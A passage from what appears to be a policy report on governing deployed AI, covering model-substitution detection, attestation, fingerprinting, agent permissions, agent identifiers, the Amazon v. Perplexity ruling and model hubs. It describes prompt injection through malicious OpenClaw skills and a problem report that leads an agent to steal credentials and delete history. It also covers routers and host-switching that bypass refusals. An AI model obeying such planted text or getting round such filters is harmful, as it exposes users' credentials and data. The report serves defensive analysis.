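The last two rows concern the same model on two hosts, so how a host serves a substitute can affect detection as much as which substitute it picks. Doubling the requests to 400 didn't improve detection in the last row. The hardest substitutes to detect may also be the least harmful, since an older release from the same developer may behave much like the new one. However, the difference between them could be a safety fix.

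The audit's results depended heavily on which configurations it counted as honest. When the researchers left out settings that discourage repetition, the false-alarm rate for the model developer's own service rose to 26.9% on short answers. Even with the full range of configurations, the audit flagged one host at least 79% of the time because the host adds its own instructions to every request, a practice it openly documents.

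An audit of this kind costs less than 16 cents in requests and takes two to eight minutes on a powerful chip, so the invoice firm could run one every week. But the auditor must have the model's weights, which rules out closed models unless the provider helps.

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes one way to detect a substituted model, for services that display a short summary of the model's reasoning beside its answer. Before the service opens, a trusted auditor assigns each model a secret list containing about 30% of the vocabulary and trains a small add-on that makes the model favour those words in its summaries. The auditor later counts those words in the summaries to check which model wrote them. In tests on four small models, with half the summaries coming from a substitute, this caught an average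 of 97.5% to 100% of the substitute's summaries, depending on the subject, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The quality of the answers stayed about the same.

The count certifies only the summary, so a host could use the advertised model for the summary and a cheaper one for the answer. Rewriting the summaries through another language reduced detection to 79% on average and 57% in the worst case. A substitute trained to imitate the marked summaries fooled the auditor up to 63% of the time. The method is therefore more useful for helping a provider prove its honesty than for catching one that is trying to cheat.

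### Resellers that misstate their models

Field studies have found many services whose answers don't match the model they claim to run. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues looked at unofficial resellers that get around providers' regional restrictions. Among 92 research projects from two 2024 conferences that called a language model through an API, 21 used at least one such reseller. The researchers traced the resellers' addresses through other public code and found 17 services in 187 papers. Individuals whose identities weren't transparent ran 15 of the 17, so a cheated customer would struggle to find anyone to sue.

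Researchers tested eight models on each of three popular resellers. Their main tool sends a fixed set of questions and matches the answers to the nearest known model. Of the 24 combinations, 11 matched the wrong model, and three more matched the right one poorly. Answers from two resellers' GPT-5 most closely matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. On test services whose true model the researchers knew, the tool wrongly flagged 3% of the cases with no substitution and missed 5% of substitutions, so tool error alone is unlikely to explain 11 mismatches out of 24.

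The individual matches are less certain than the total. The model identified as GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test, a much smaller gap than expected for such a small model. The tool may have correctly detected a change but misidentified the model. It also matched one reseller's GPT-5-mini to the full GPT-5, a substitution that would not save the reseller money.

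A model that passes an identity check can still perform much worse than expected. Gemini 2.5 Flash from all three resellers matched Google's model, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% through the resellers, against 84% through Google. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had cut the model's time for reasoning. If so, a service that got most of the questions wrong would have satisfied a rule requiring "Gemini 2.5 Flash". Price did not predict how much accuracy fell.

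Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, examined ten commercial gateways, services similar to OpenRouter. They trained classifiers on answers from the official services, where 97% of GPT-5's answers were correctly identified. At five of the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, between 89% and 97% of the answers were identified as GPT-5's. At the other four, the figures were 71%, 48%, 35% and 13%. If the classifier never mistook a substitute for GPT-5, the 13% figure would mean that about 86% of that gateway's answers came from another model. Unusual settings could explain part of the difference from the official service. One gateway also charged 63% more for GPT-4o than its published prices implied.

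These studies show that a customer who buys a named model from an intermediary can't assume they are getting that model. They don't give a rate of substitution for the whole market, because Lin and colleagues took a snapshot of ten services, and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues excluded companies such as OpenRouter that disclose where they send requests.

### Attestation

Attestation replaces guesses from a model's answers with cryptographic evidence about the machine that produced them. It usually works like this:

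1. The host loads its server software into a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the hardware that the host's own staff cannot read or alter while it runs.
2. The hardware calculates a hash of that software, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single bit. The software does the same for the weights file.
3. The hardware signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip maker. It includes a random number from the verifier, so the host can't reuse an old report.
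4. The verifier checks the signature, then compares the hashes with those of the approved software and model.
5. If they match, the customer sends requests over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area, which stops the host from diverting them.

The comparison needs a reliable list of approved hashes. Anyone can calculate the hash of an open-weight model. For a closed model, a safety tester with access to the weights could publish the hash of the exact version it tested, so a match would show that the model in use is the one that was tested. Somebody also has to inspect the server software, since a signed program could forward requests to another model. Cai and colleagues therefore think the software should be open source.

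Customers have to trust the chip maker instead of the host. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists the maker's master keys, its firmware, and side channels (leaks through things like timing or power use) as possible weaknesses. Song also objects that the method works only on certain chips, which don't include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

Running a model on protected hardware seems to slow it only modestly. Cai and colleagues ran a Llama model with 8 billion weights on one Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 simultaneous requests, protection reduced the output from 971 to 943 tokens a second, or 2.9%. With a single request the reduction was 15%, and users waited 9% to 16% longer for the first word. The 2.9% figure would matter most to a busy host, although the slowdown might be different for a frontier model spread over many chips. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) describes protected hardware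 as the only practical way at present to shield a running model and its data from the host.

Availability is the bigger obstacle. *Beyond Training* (2026), which rates twenty ways of governing AI models in use, estimates that attestation is two to three years from deployment. Cloud companies already have the hardware, but the major model APIs did not offer customers the signed evidence as of May 2026, according to the APIs' documentation. A host that profits from substituting models has no reason to offer this evidence unless customers or regulators insist.

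A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to trust a chip maker. It shows mathematically that a computation took place as claimed, without revealing the private data involved. *Beyond Training* estimated that such proofs for language models were five to ten years away. Two months later, Song had a working system that lets the host run its model normally and prove randomly chosen parts of the computation afterwards. An ordinary processor can check a proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights in about 10 milliseconds, but producing one took seven and a half minutes on a graphics chip, and frontier models are hundreds or thousands of times larger.

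Under Song's default settings, a host could also replace just under half the words of every answer and still pass. Song argues that a host that wants to save money will usually send the whole request to a cheaper model instead. Lowering this tolerance to 10% would make each proof about 6.6 times as expensive.

Neither technique reveals what anyone used the model for. If the dishonest employee uses an attested model to forge an invoice, the signed report is the same as for an honest invoice. Attestation can make misuse harder to see, because the protected area can hide customers' requests from the host. A regulator could respond by requiring a filter inside the attested software. The report would then prove that the filter was running, but not that it worked.

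Attestation can also restrict which models a device's owner can run on it. *AttestLLM* (2025) describes a system in which a protected part of the user's device checks randomly chosen layers of the model for a hidden mark and forces a reset if the mark is missing. This could stop someone from running an altered model on that device, but not on a computer without the check.

### Identifying derivatives

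A hash can confirm that a copy of a model is exact, but it can't identify a modified copy, because even slight retraining produces a completely different hash. Recognising a modified copy requires a fingerprint that survives the modification. A file name revealed that Cursor's Composer 2 was derived from another model, but investigators can't rely on finding such a clue.

*Who Built This Model?* (2026) proposes a method for investigators who have a model's weights. It separates each large table of weights into the strengths of its main patterns and the directions they point in. The strengths help to distinguish model families, and the directions help to distinguish closely related models. The paper argues that earlier methods fail in many cases because they oversimplify a complicated structure.

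If a suspect model is available only as a service, it has to be identified from its answers. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find unusual prompts that push a base model and its descendants, meaning retrained or compressed versions, towards the same choice of words. The method works for models already in circulation because developers don't have to plant anything in advance. In tests on five base models and about 700 descendants, it recognised most of the descendants with almost no false matches.

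Anyone searching a large website this way would first need a precise error rate in place of "almost no". If a method wrongly matched one model in a thousand, a search of two million models would produce about 2,000 false leads. The same error rate would matter much less to a regulator checking one supplier's model against ten named parent models.

*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies models by the internal patterns associated with refusing harmful requests, and reports high accuracy on 76 derivatives. The method may be poorly suited to the most dangerous copies, because their makers set out to change how the model refuses. Results on ordinary derivatives don't show whether the fingerprint survives a deliberate attempt to remove it. Fingerprints can also be faked. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite an experiment, GhostPrint, in which researchers trained a weaker model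 to pass as a stronger one in fingerprint tests.

Developers could avoid some of this investigation by recording which version each model was made from. Whoever modifies a model would sign a statement giving the hashes of the version they started from and the version they produced, so that a firm could trace its copy back through each change. The signatures would show who made each statement, but not whether it was true, and someone who removed a model's safeguards could publish the modified model without a statement.

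## Changing the agent software and the tools

Even perfect proof of which model is running would not show what an agent may do with it. That depends largely on text files, settings and outside services, which a firm can change without changing the model.

### Where an agent's rules are

The invoice agent has rules in four places. The model is trained to refuse some requests. An instruction file, usually plain text that the agent software adds to each request, describes how the firm wants the work done, such as never paying a new supplier before the finance director agrees. Permissions in the agent software determine which tools the model can call, how much it can spend, and when the software must stop and ask a person. The tools and outside services have their own terms; the bank, for example, might delay the first payment to any new payee, whether a person or an agent ordered it.

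A payment limit can be written as an instruction to the model or set as a permission in the agent software. A $5,000 limit in the instruction file depends on the model following it, and a cleverly worded invoice might cause the model to ignore it. If the limit is a permission, the software rejects any larger payment, whatever the model writes. Either limit fails if the wrong person can edit the file or the settings. A limit that the bank attaches to the firm's access key is safer, because only people the bank recognises can change it.

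An agent's authority can change after the agent checks it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, imagine a company that mistakenly lets its buying agent spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000 while the agent is negotiating. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the corrected limit. Reid and colleagues suggest that the agent should confirm its authority just before it commits, and that a marketplace could add a cooling-off period.

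Products already differ in whether they ask for approval before acting. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT Agent, which uses websites on a user's behalf, asks for approval at checkout. Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent, works on its own once the user starts it. HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, requires approval by default but lets the customer turn it off.

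### Replacing one part of the invoice agent

Suppose the firm replaces one part of its agent and keeps the rest.

| Part replaced | What the firm loses | What still applies |
|---|---|---|
| Model, with one from another provider | The old model's refusals; the old provider's filters and monitoring | The new provider's rules; the instruction file; permissions; the bank's checks |
| Agent software | Spending limits, approval steps and logs; the instruction file, unless someone copies it | The model's refusals; the provider's filters; the bank's checks |
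| Payment tool | The tool's own checks, such as a list of approved suppliers | The model's refusals; the provider's filters; the instruction file; permissions that cover the new tool; the bank's checks |

Replacing a model or tool can stop a rule from working even if the rule stays in place. A new model may follow the old instruction file less reliably. Or a firm may replace its payment function with a browser that logs in to the bank's website. If the agent software requires approval only for calls to the payment function, the agent can now pay without approval by clicking buttons on the website.

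Even if the dishonest employee replaced both the model and the agent software, the new agent couldn't pay anyone without the firm's bank credentials. If the credentials are in a settings file the employee can read, the employee can copy them. The firm gets more protection by storing them where its own agent can use them but staff can't see them, and by asking the bank to apply the limit.

The model's provider has no control over most changes to the agent software and tools. If it doesn't supply the agent software, it can't even tell whether that software includes an approval step that its policy requires.

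### What commercial products let users replace

Staufer and colleagues documented 30 prominent agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. Nine let users choose among models from different providers. Twenty support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect tools. With MCP, each tool runs behind a small server that describes the tool's functions to any compatible agent software. Twenty-three of the agents are fully closed products. The agent software's code is public for the other seven, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI.

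Judging by these figures, users of mainstream agents can replace tools more easily than models, and can seldom alter the agent software itself. MCP is a coordinating standard in Lessig's sense, so a tool built for one product will work with many others. Nearly all the agents depend on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, so a customer who switches models usually exchanges one large provider's usage policy for another's.

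A closed product can still have weak safeguards. Staufer and colleagues found no documented safeguards against harmful actions for nine of the 30 agents, and platforms for building agents generally make safeguards optional for the customer. Some companies may have protections they don't describe, since the Index relies on public information and only four companies sent substantive comments.

The Index probably understates how much users can replace. It covers products that work with little setup and leaves out the programming frameworks developers use to build their own agents. Its coverage also ends just before open agent software became popular with the public.

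### OpenClaw and its skills

OpenClaw is open-source agent software that appeared in January 2026 and, according to Reid and colleagues, soon became the fastest-growing project on GitHub. People used it to check in for flights, deal with customer service systems and manage their personal accounts. Users can rewrite its instructions, widen its permissions and connect it to the model they choose. Private users also don't need approval from a compliance department.

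Users extend OpenClaw with skills, which are packages of instructions and sometimes code that equip an agent for a new task. Anyone can write a skill and share it through an online market. Staufer and colleagues cite a February 2026 article from the news site The Decoder, which reported that malicious skills had turned OpenClaw into a way to deliver malware.

A malicious skill can do harm through its documentation, without exploiting a programming error. The model reads this documentation as guidance, and the agent software carries out what the model decides, with whatever access the user has granted. Reid and colleagues cite research by Qu and colleagues, who hid harmful instructions in skill documentation and regularly got past both the models' safety training and the surrounding defences in four major agent frameworks.

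The harmful text can also arrive during ordinary work. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who asks OpenClaw to summarise recent problem reports about a software project. One report contains hidden instructions to read the developer's cloud credentials, send them to an outsider and delete the project's history. The agent has the developer's access to the machine, so every step works, and the log records normal-looking tool calls.

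In these cases the user wanted the agent to protect the credentials, but the agent followed a stranger's text instead. The user wasn't trying to evade anybody's rules. The freedom to add parts can therefore put users themselves at risk, as well as others.

The operator of a skill market can enforce policies by inspecting skills, removing them and banning their publishers. Reid and colleagues recommend that publishers sign their tools cryptographically and that the operators of tool directories check the tools and withdraw bad ones. A signature shows who published a tool and whether anyone has altered it since, but a malicious publisher can also sign its tools. Users can also install skills from outside the market.

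Inspection may become harder as the number of tools grows. Chen and colleagues estimate that public directories list tens of thousands of MCP servers. Reid and colleagues report that AISI found signs of AI authorship in 6% of such servers in early 2025 and 62% a year later. If agents write tools faster than people can read them, a market will have to rely on automatic checks, and attackers can test malicious skills against those checks before publishing them.

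An organisation can regain some control by choosing the software its staff use. Microsoft built Scout on OpenClaw's technology and sells it with security and administrative controls. An employer can require those controls on computers it manages, though an employee can still run OpenClaw at home.

### Model providers that restrict outside agent software

OpenClaw still needs a model, and in 2026 many of its users wanted to use Claude. Anthropic charged subscribers a flat monthly fee, which suited a person typing questions better than an agent running all day. From 4 April, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their plans to power OpenClaw. Subscribers could still connect it to Claude, but had to pay for what they used, through either the API or a new "extra usage" system, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026).

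The Next Web (2026) reported that the change left thousands of users facing costs up to 50 times higher, and that Anthropic planned to extend it to all outside agent software within weeks. *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw*, by a writer for the research firm Forrester, put the new cost of a daily assistant at $25 to $50 a day, or $750 to $1,500 a month, and called it unacceptable. In its email to subscribers, Anthropic gave limited capacity as a reason. OpenClaw's creator, who had joined OpenAI in February, called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers.

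In May, Anthropic brought back support for outside agent software on its paid plans, but with a separate monthly credit. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported that the new limits gave OpenAI a chance to attract heavy users to Codex.

Some of Google's customers described harsher treatment. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Please stop banning paid Antigravity subscribers for using OpenClaw (Error 403)*, paying users of its coding product Antigravity complained that they had lost their accounts. One blamed the loss on a different program, OpenCode, and said they had never tried OpenClaw. The users asked Google to slow down heavy users instead of banning them, and to provide an approved way to use their paid allowance with outside tools. The thread has only the customers' side, so it can't establish why Google acted.

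Users could pay the new price, change models, go back to the provider's own software or give up. The press coverage and the forum thread show that some were angry and that a rival wanted their business, but not how many chose each option.

Anthropic's restriction did little to prevent misuse, because anyone willing to pay by usage could keep running OpenClaw with Claude. But it shows that a provider can use its accounts to influence which agent software people choose. For instance, a provider could offer a dangerous capability only through its own agent software, so that customers couldn't remove the approval steps and logs. That would give the provider power over competitors as well as criminals, because it would decide which agent software is safe enough while often selling a rival product. Such a restriction would also have no effect on someone running an open-weight model privately.

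### Asking an agent to identify itself

For that last case, *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) looks for controls that don't depend on the model's provider. Its term "decentralised deployment" covers agents that users run on their own or rented machines, and agents that users assemble from several companies' systems, each of which may seem too minor to monitor on its own.

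Such an agent can plan a bank transfer without anyone's help, but it needs a bank to carry it out. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that the providers of tools and services could refuse any agent that doesn't carry an identifier. (They also consider oversight by the companies that rent out computing power.)

#### What an identifier contains

An agent identifier shows the recipient of a message or request that an AI agent is involved, and sometimes which one. It might be a watermark in an image, or a short line of text in the header of a request to a bank (the header is the part of a web request that describes the sender). Its designer has to decide which of an agent's outputs should carry it, who should be able to see it, and whether it should identify a particular agent or only show that the sender is an agent.

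An identifier that points to a particular agent can come with an agent card, which holds further information:

- about the underlying system, such as its safety test results and past incidents
- about this particular agent, such as its goals, permissions and tools
- about the people and companies responsible, including its user, its developer and the company that runs it.

The bank might learn from the invoice agent's card that the agent belongs to the firm, has passed a security test and may pay only existing suppliers. If someone later reported fraudulent payments, a regulator could match the identifier on the transactions to the card, then ask the company running the agent to investigate or shut it down.

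#### Who issues it

A company that runs agents for its customers can attach identifiers to them itself. People who run their own agents would need software to add an identifier, and probably an independent body to certify it. Chan and colleagues compare such bodies to the certificate authorities that vouch for websites. They cite Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues website certificates automatically and for free, and did much to spread encrypted web connections.

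A website certificate proves who controls an address, but scammers can get one too. An agent certificate that anyone could get automatically would have the same weakness. It might show a bank that the agent is the same one it dealt with last week, but not that the agent is safe. To certify safety, someone would have to test the agent, which would be slower and cost money.

The proposal applies Lessig's point about digital certificates to agents, since the bank's check works however much a user changes the agent software. But agent cards do more than the certificates Lessig discussed, because they describe software as well as identify a person. The firm could obtain a card for an agent with a $5,000 limit and then remove the limit from the agent, leaving a valid signature on a false description. The bank could ask for attestation of the software that is running, or apply the limit itself and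 ignore that part of the card.

#### Agents that pass as people

An agent can avoid presenting an identifier by using a website as a person would. Chan and colleagues suggest detecting disguised agents with tests like the puzzles websites use to block bots, or requiring proof of human identity for high-risk actions. They warn that an agent might generate false identity documents or steal real ones, and that any test would have to keep working as agents improve. They also expect many users to choose the official API because it is easier. That seems right for honest customers, but a fraudster has good reason to put up with the inconvenience of avoiding it.

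By the end of 2025, several well-known products already looked like human visitors to websites. In the Index, Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 agents published stable names and network addresses that websites could use to recognise them. Six identified themselves to websites much as the Chrome browser does. The makers of Browser Use advertised that it could get past anti-bot systems. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website check them against a key that OpenAI publishes.

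Identifiers also can't stop an agent that needs no outside service. For example, a model running on a laptop can draft a threatening letter or write malware offline.

#### Privacy and competition

If agents take over much of what people do, records about agents will also reveal much about their users. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or the companies running agents could use these records for surveillance. They recommend collecting no more data than the risk justifies, and letting investigators see data that identifies a person only if the investigators can show a compelling need.

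They see a related danger to competition. If banks, shops and other useful services admitted only agents from certified companies, people would have to use those companies even if they served their users poorly. A certified company might keep excessive records because a government demanded it, or its agents might not work in the user's language. If there were only a few such companies, their faults could also affect everyone at once. People who run open-weight models for independence would lose much of it.

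Chan and colleagues don't call for immediate adoption, and they suggest several ways to reduce the harm:

- Start with voluntary standards and free, open-source software for adding identifiers.
- Require identifiers only for high-risk services, such as laboratories that handle pathogens or dangerous chemicals.
- Concentrate on businesses rather than personal use.
- Let services admit agents without identifiers, but take the omission into account when a court decides whether the user is liable for harm.

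The last option lets users run an unidentified agent but gives them a reason not to. It works only if investigators can find the user afterwards, which is difficult without an identifier. That difficulty is a serious problem for a website that anyone can visit, though it may not matter much for a bank that already knows its customer.

### Agent identity in 2026

Two years later, in an August 2026 analysis for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues concluded that the technical parts of such a system exist, but that nobody has the job of issuing identifiers to every agent. Their analysis distinguishes three settings by who governs the agents that interact there.

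| Setting | Who sets the rules | Example with the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation | The organisation that runs all the agents | The agent asks the firm's own purchasing agent about an order |
| Several organisations under shared rules | The members, or the company that runs the platform | The agent deals with suppliers' agents on a trading platform |
| The open internet | Nobody | The agent receives a message from an unknown agent |

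A firm can give its own agents identities, and a platform can refuse members that don't identify theirs. On the open internet, companies can identify the agents they run but have no commercial reason to identify anyone else's, so people who host their own agents have no comparable source of identifiers. A service can't reasonably demand an identifier from every agent, because doing so would exclude many harmless agents whose owners had nowhere to get one.

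Several voluntary standards exist for identifying agents. Web Bot Auth lets automated programs identify themselves in their web requests. Decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials let an agent present signed statements about itself without a central register. Reid and colleagues consider the identifier and credential standards mature, but note that a credential means little unless the recipient trusts its issuer. They found no equivalent of Let's Encrypt for agents, and suggest that a standards body with government funding might be best placed to set one up.

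Withdrawing a credential is another unsolved problem. The issuer of a decentralised credential has no reliable way to tell everyone who might accept it that it has been withdrawn, whereas a bank can block a cancelled card because it approves each payment. Current systems deal with this by making credentials expire quickly, which suits an agent that runs for an hour better than one that runs for a year.

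One person can also create many agents and give each a different identity. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents per person. If a website bans one agent, its owner can send another. Reid and colleagues propose tying every agent to a verified person or organisation, so that others can see when agents share an owner. That would make bans more effective, but it would reduce the anonymity that Chan and colleagues wanted to protect.

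Payment services have gone further than most others in identifying agents. Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026 for some customers of two large banks, Commonwealth Bank and Westpac. It lets the shop, the shop's bank and the customer's bank each recognise when an agent has made a purchase. Visa and the payment company Stripe launched similar systems at about the same time. Identifying agents is easier for card companies than on the open web, because every cardholder already has an account with a bank that has checked their identity, and the agent's identity can depend on the customer's.

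### Amazon against Perplexity

A shop has less control over its visitors than a bank has over its accounts, and it may go to court when an agent won't identify itself. Amazon sued Perplexity over its Comet browser in November 2025, having already threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent on Amazon's website.

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar California law. The federal law applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). In that case, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that a website can shut out another company even when users have willingly given that company their passwords (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). If the company keeps accessing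 the site after a formal warning, it breaks the law. In March 2026 a trial court applied this reasoning and temporarily barred Comet's agent from Amazon accounts.

#### Who was visiting the website

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes Comet as a browser on the customer's computer. When the customer asks it to find a product, the browser requests the page from Amazon. The agent then takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon directly.

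The judges concluded that the customer was the one accessing Amazon's computers, with Comet's help. They called the agent "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law might make ordinary customers criminals for using an agent. They applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in favour of the accused.

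The ruling covers only two computer crime laws and one product, and leaves open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways. Rijo therefore goes too far in describing agent traffic as something no statute lets websites bar. A court might also treat an agent differently if it browses from its maker's servers. ChatGPT Agent, for example, runs its browser on a hosted virtual computer, so OpenAI's machines contact the website. A court could still decide that the user was in charge, but it couldn't rely on the user's own computer contacting the website, as it did in Perplexity's case.

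#### What Amazon can still do

The judges noted in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate its customers through its terms of service. Amazon could forbid agents and close the accounts of people who use them, the same sanction that an AI provider applies to its own users. But it would first have to detect the agent, and it would be punishing its own customers, who might prefer to shop elsewhere.

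Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on the case alongside McCarthy, finds the policy question hard. Website operators need some legal power to keep out attackers, and Amazon had made its wishes clear. But operators tend to claim more power than they need, and if every website's terms could create serious legal risk, people would have to study them before doing ordinary things online. Two civil liberties groups, the Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union, had urged the court to reject Amazon's reading, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

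The case also complicates the proposal to let service providers act as enforcers. A laboratory supplier might refuse an unidentified agent to keep pathogens from a terrorist, while a shop might refuse one because the agent finds lower prices elsewhere. A law that backed every refusal would help both the supplier and the shop. The Ninth Circuit sided with the customer, writing that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". This reasoning suits shopping much better than pathogen sales, where a legislature could require the supplier to check who is ordering.

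In August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider that month's ruling, calling Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues in the trial court without the temporary ban.

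## Model hubs, inference hosts and computing providers

Someone who wants to use an open-weight model doesn't need the developer's permission, but still needs a source for the weights and a computer to run them on. Model hubs such as Hugging Face store weights for download. Inference hosts run models on their own machines and sell access. Computing providers rent out machines and let customers choose the software. All of these companies can refuse a customer, but how much a refusal matters depends on the size of the model.

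### The hardware a model needs

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the memory of the chips that run it. At 4 bits per weight, a common level of compression, a trillion weights take about 500 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, and a standard server holds eight of them, for a total of 640 gigabytes.

| Model | Weights | Memory for the weights | Hardware |
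|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model | 20.9 billion | 14 GB | A laptop with 16 GB |
| A model with a trillion weights | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 7 H100s, or one server |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 H100s, or three servers |

These are minimums, because the chips also need room for the text the model is working on, and the two larger models would need twice the memory at 8 bits per weight. Newer chips hold more, so fewer are needed, but the total memory required is the same. Many large models use only a small share of their weights for each word, so a user who accepts slow answers can keep the rest in cheaper memory or on a disk.

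The invoice firm could therefore run the small model on a machine it already owns, but it would have to buy or rent three servers to run K3. Renting their 24 chips at an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour would cost about $630,000 a year, which is far too much for reading invoices. A criminal who needed K3 for only ten hours would pay $720. That price is a smaller obstacle than having to deal with a company that rents out servers.

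Image generators need much less. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that people can adapt one to depict a particular person with as few as 20 photographs, 15 minutes and 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. A good gaming computer has that much memory, so people can do this without a host or computing provider.

Most customers who could run a large model themselves still have a reason to use a host, because a host serves many customers on the same chips and none of them pays for idle hours. They also have many hosts to choose from. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick (2026) counted at least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, that offered DeepSeek's latest model.

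### What hubs remove, and where it goes

*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) quotes Hugging Face's first terms of service, from May 2021. They did little more than prohibit content that was misleading, unlawful or in breach of others' rights, and let the company remove anything at its discretion.

Hugging Face wrote fuller rules after a controversy in 2022. Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about AI, had trained a language model on posts from 4chan's politics board, a forum known for racist abuse, and uploaded it as GPT-4chan. Hugging Face first restricted access and then disabled downloads. The instructions for text-generation-webui, a popular program for running models at home, later included a note that Hugging Face had shut the model down, along with torrents and direct downloads for copies elsewhere.

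*Deepfakes on Demand* examined models adapted to produce images of real people. It found almost 35,000 of them available to download, mostly on Civitai, a hub for image generators. People had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022, and 96% of the models depicted women. Targets included celebrities and Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

At the time, Hugging Face prohibited models that depict identifiable people without their consent, but it seemed to act mainly on complaints and still hosted almost 200 of them. Civitai's rules dealt mostly with the sample images visitors could see on its pages. It let people request the removal of their likeness and banned photorealistic depictions of minors, but it did not explicitly ban models for making images of real adults without their consent. Many of the models carried tags such as "nsfw" or "porn".

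Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* (2025) that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's written rules were stricter than Civitai's had been, but its staff had not caught the models.

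Compared with the earlier count of 35,000, this suggests that perhaps one in seven banned models had reappeared on Hugging Face by then. The two counts used different methods, and other copies will have gone to other sites or stayed on people's computers. But most of the models seem to have become harder to find, and someone looking for a picture of a classmate may give up sooner than a collector would. Download numbers from before and after the ban would measure this better than the number of files.

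A hub can use hashes to block exact copies of a file it has removed, but not modified ones. It can also restrict a model without deleting it, by making people log in, accept terms or wait for approval. That gives the hub a record of who downloaded the file from it, but not of who got a copy from someone else.

Hubs can restrict access to the largest models more effectively because such large files are hard to share elsewhere. K3 is 1,400 gigabytes, which would take about 31 hours to download over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, and few volunteers will store and distribute a file that large for strangers. Anyone can share a deepfake model, however, because it may be a small add-on to a generator that people already have.

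### One model under several hosts' rules

A hub loses sight of a model once someone has downloaded it, whereas an inference host receives every request. Partnership on AI therefore considers that hosting services which run models have powers similar to an application developer's, such as monitoring use, even though they had no part in training the model. (This assumes that the host is running the model it advertises.)

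*Here's How DeepSeek Censorship Actually Works* (Zeyi Yang, *Wired*, 2025) compared DeepSeek's R1 model on DeepSeek's own app, on the American host Together AI, and on a *Wired* computer. The app refused questions on subjects that are sensitive in China, or began an answer and then deleted it. The other two did not have that layer of censorship, although the model still showed some bias from its training. All three used weights from DeepSeek, and the difference came from the controls the operator had added around the model.

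Moving to another host lets people escape a filter whatever its purpose. Most readers outside China will be glad that people could escape this one, but the same move also works against the filter Moonshot runs on Kimi K3.

Other hosts add their own rules to the model developer's. Amazon's 2025 documentation for Bedrock, its model-hosting service, describes automated checks for breaches of both Amazon's acceptable use policy and the model developer's policy. Amazon can ask a customer to explain suspicious activity and can suspend the customer's access. A firm that used DeepSeek's model through Bedrock would have to follow Amazon's rules as well as DeepSeek's. If the firm ran the same weights on a rented server, Bedrock's checks would not apply, though the server's owner would have its own terms.

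Routers complicate enforcement further because they choose a host for each request. In 2025, OpenRouter's developer documentation described a setting that automatically tries another model when the first one's hosts are down, are too busy, or refuse to answer because of content moderation. Most developers presumably want this setting so that their product keeps working when a filter blocks a harmless request. It also makes getting around a refusal almost effortless, since the user doesn't have to notice that the first host refused.

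A router could drop hosts that have no filter, or tell hosts when a customer has just had a dangerous request refused elsewhere. But it has a commercial reason not to, because customers use it for the choice it offers.

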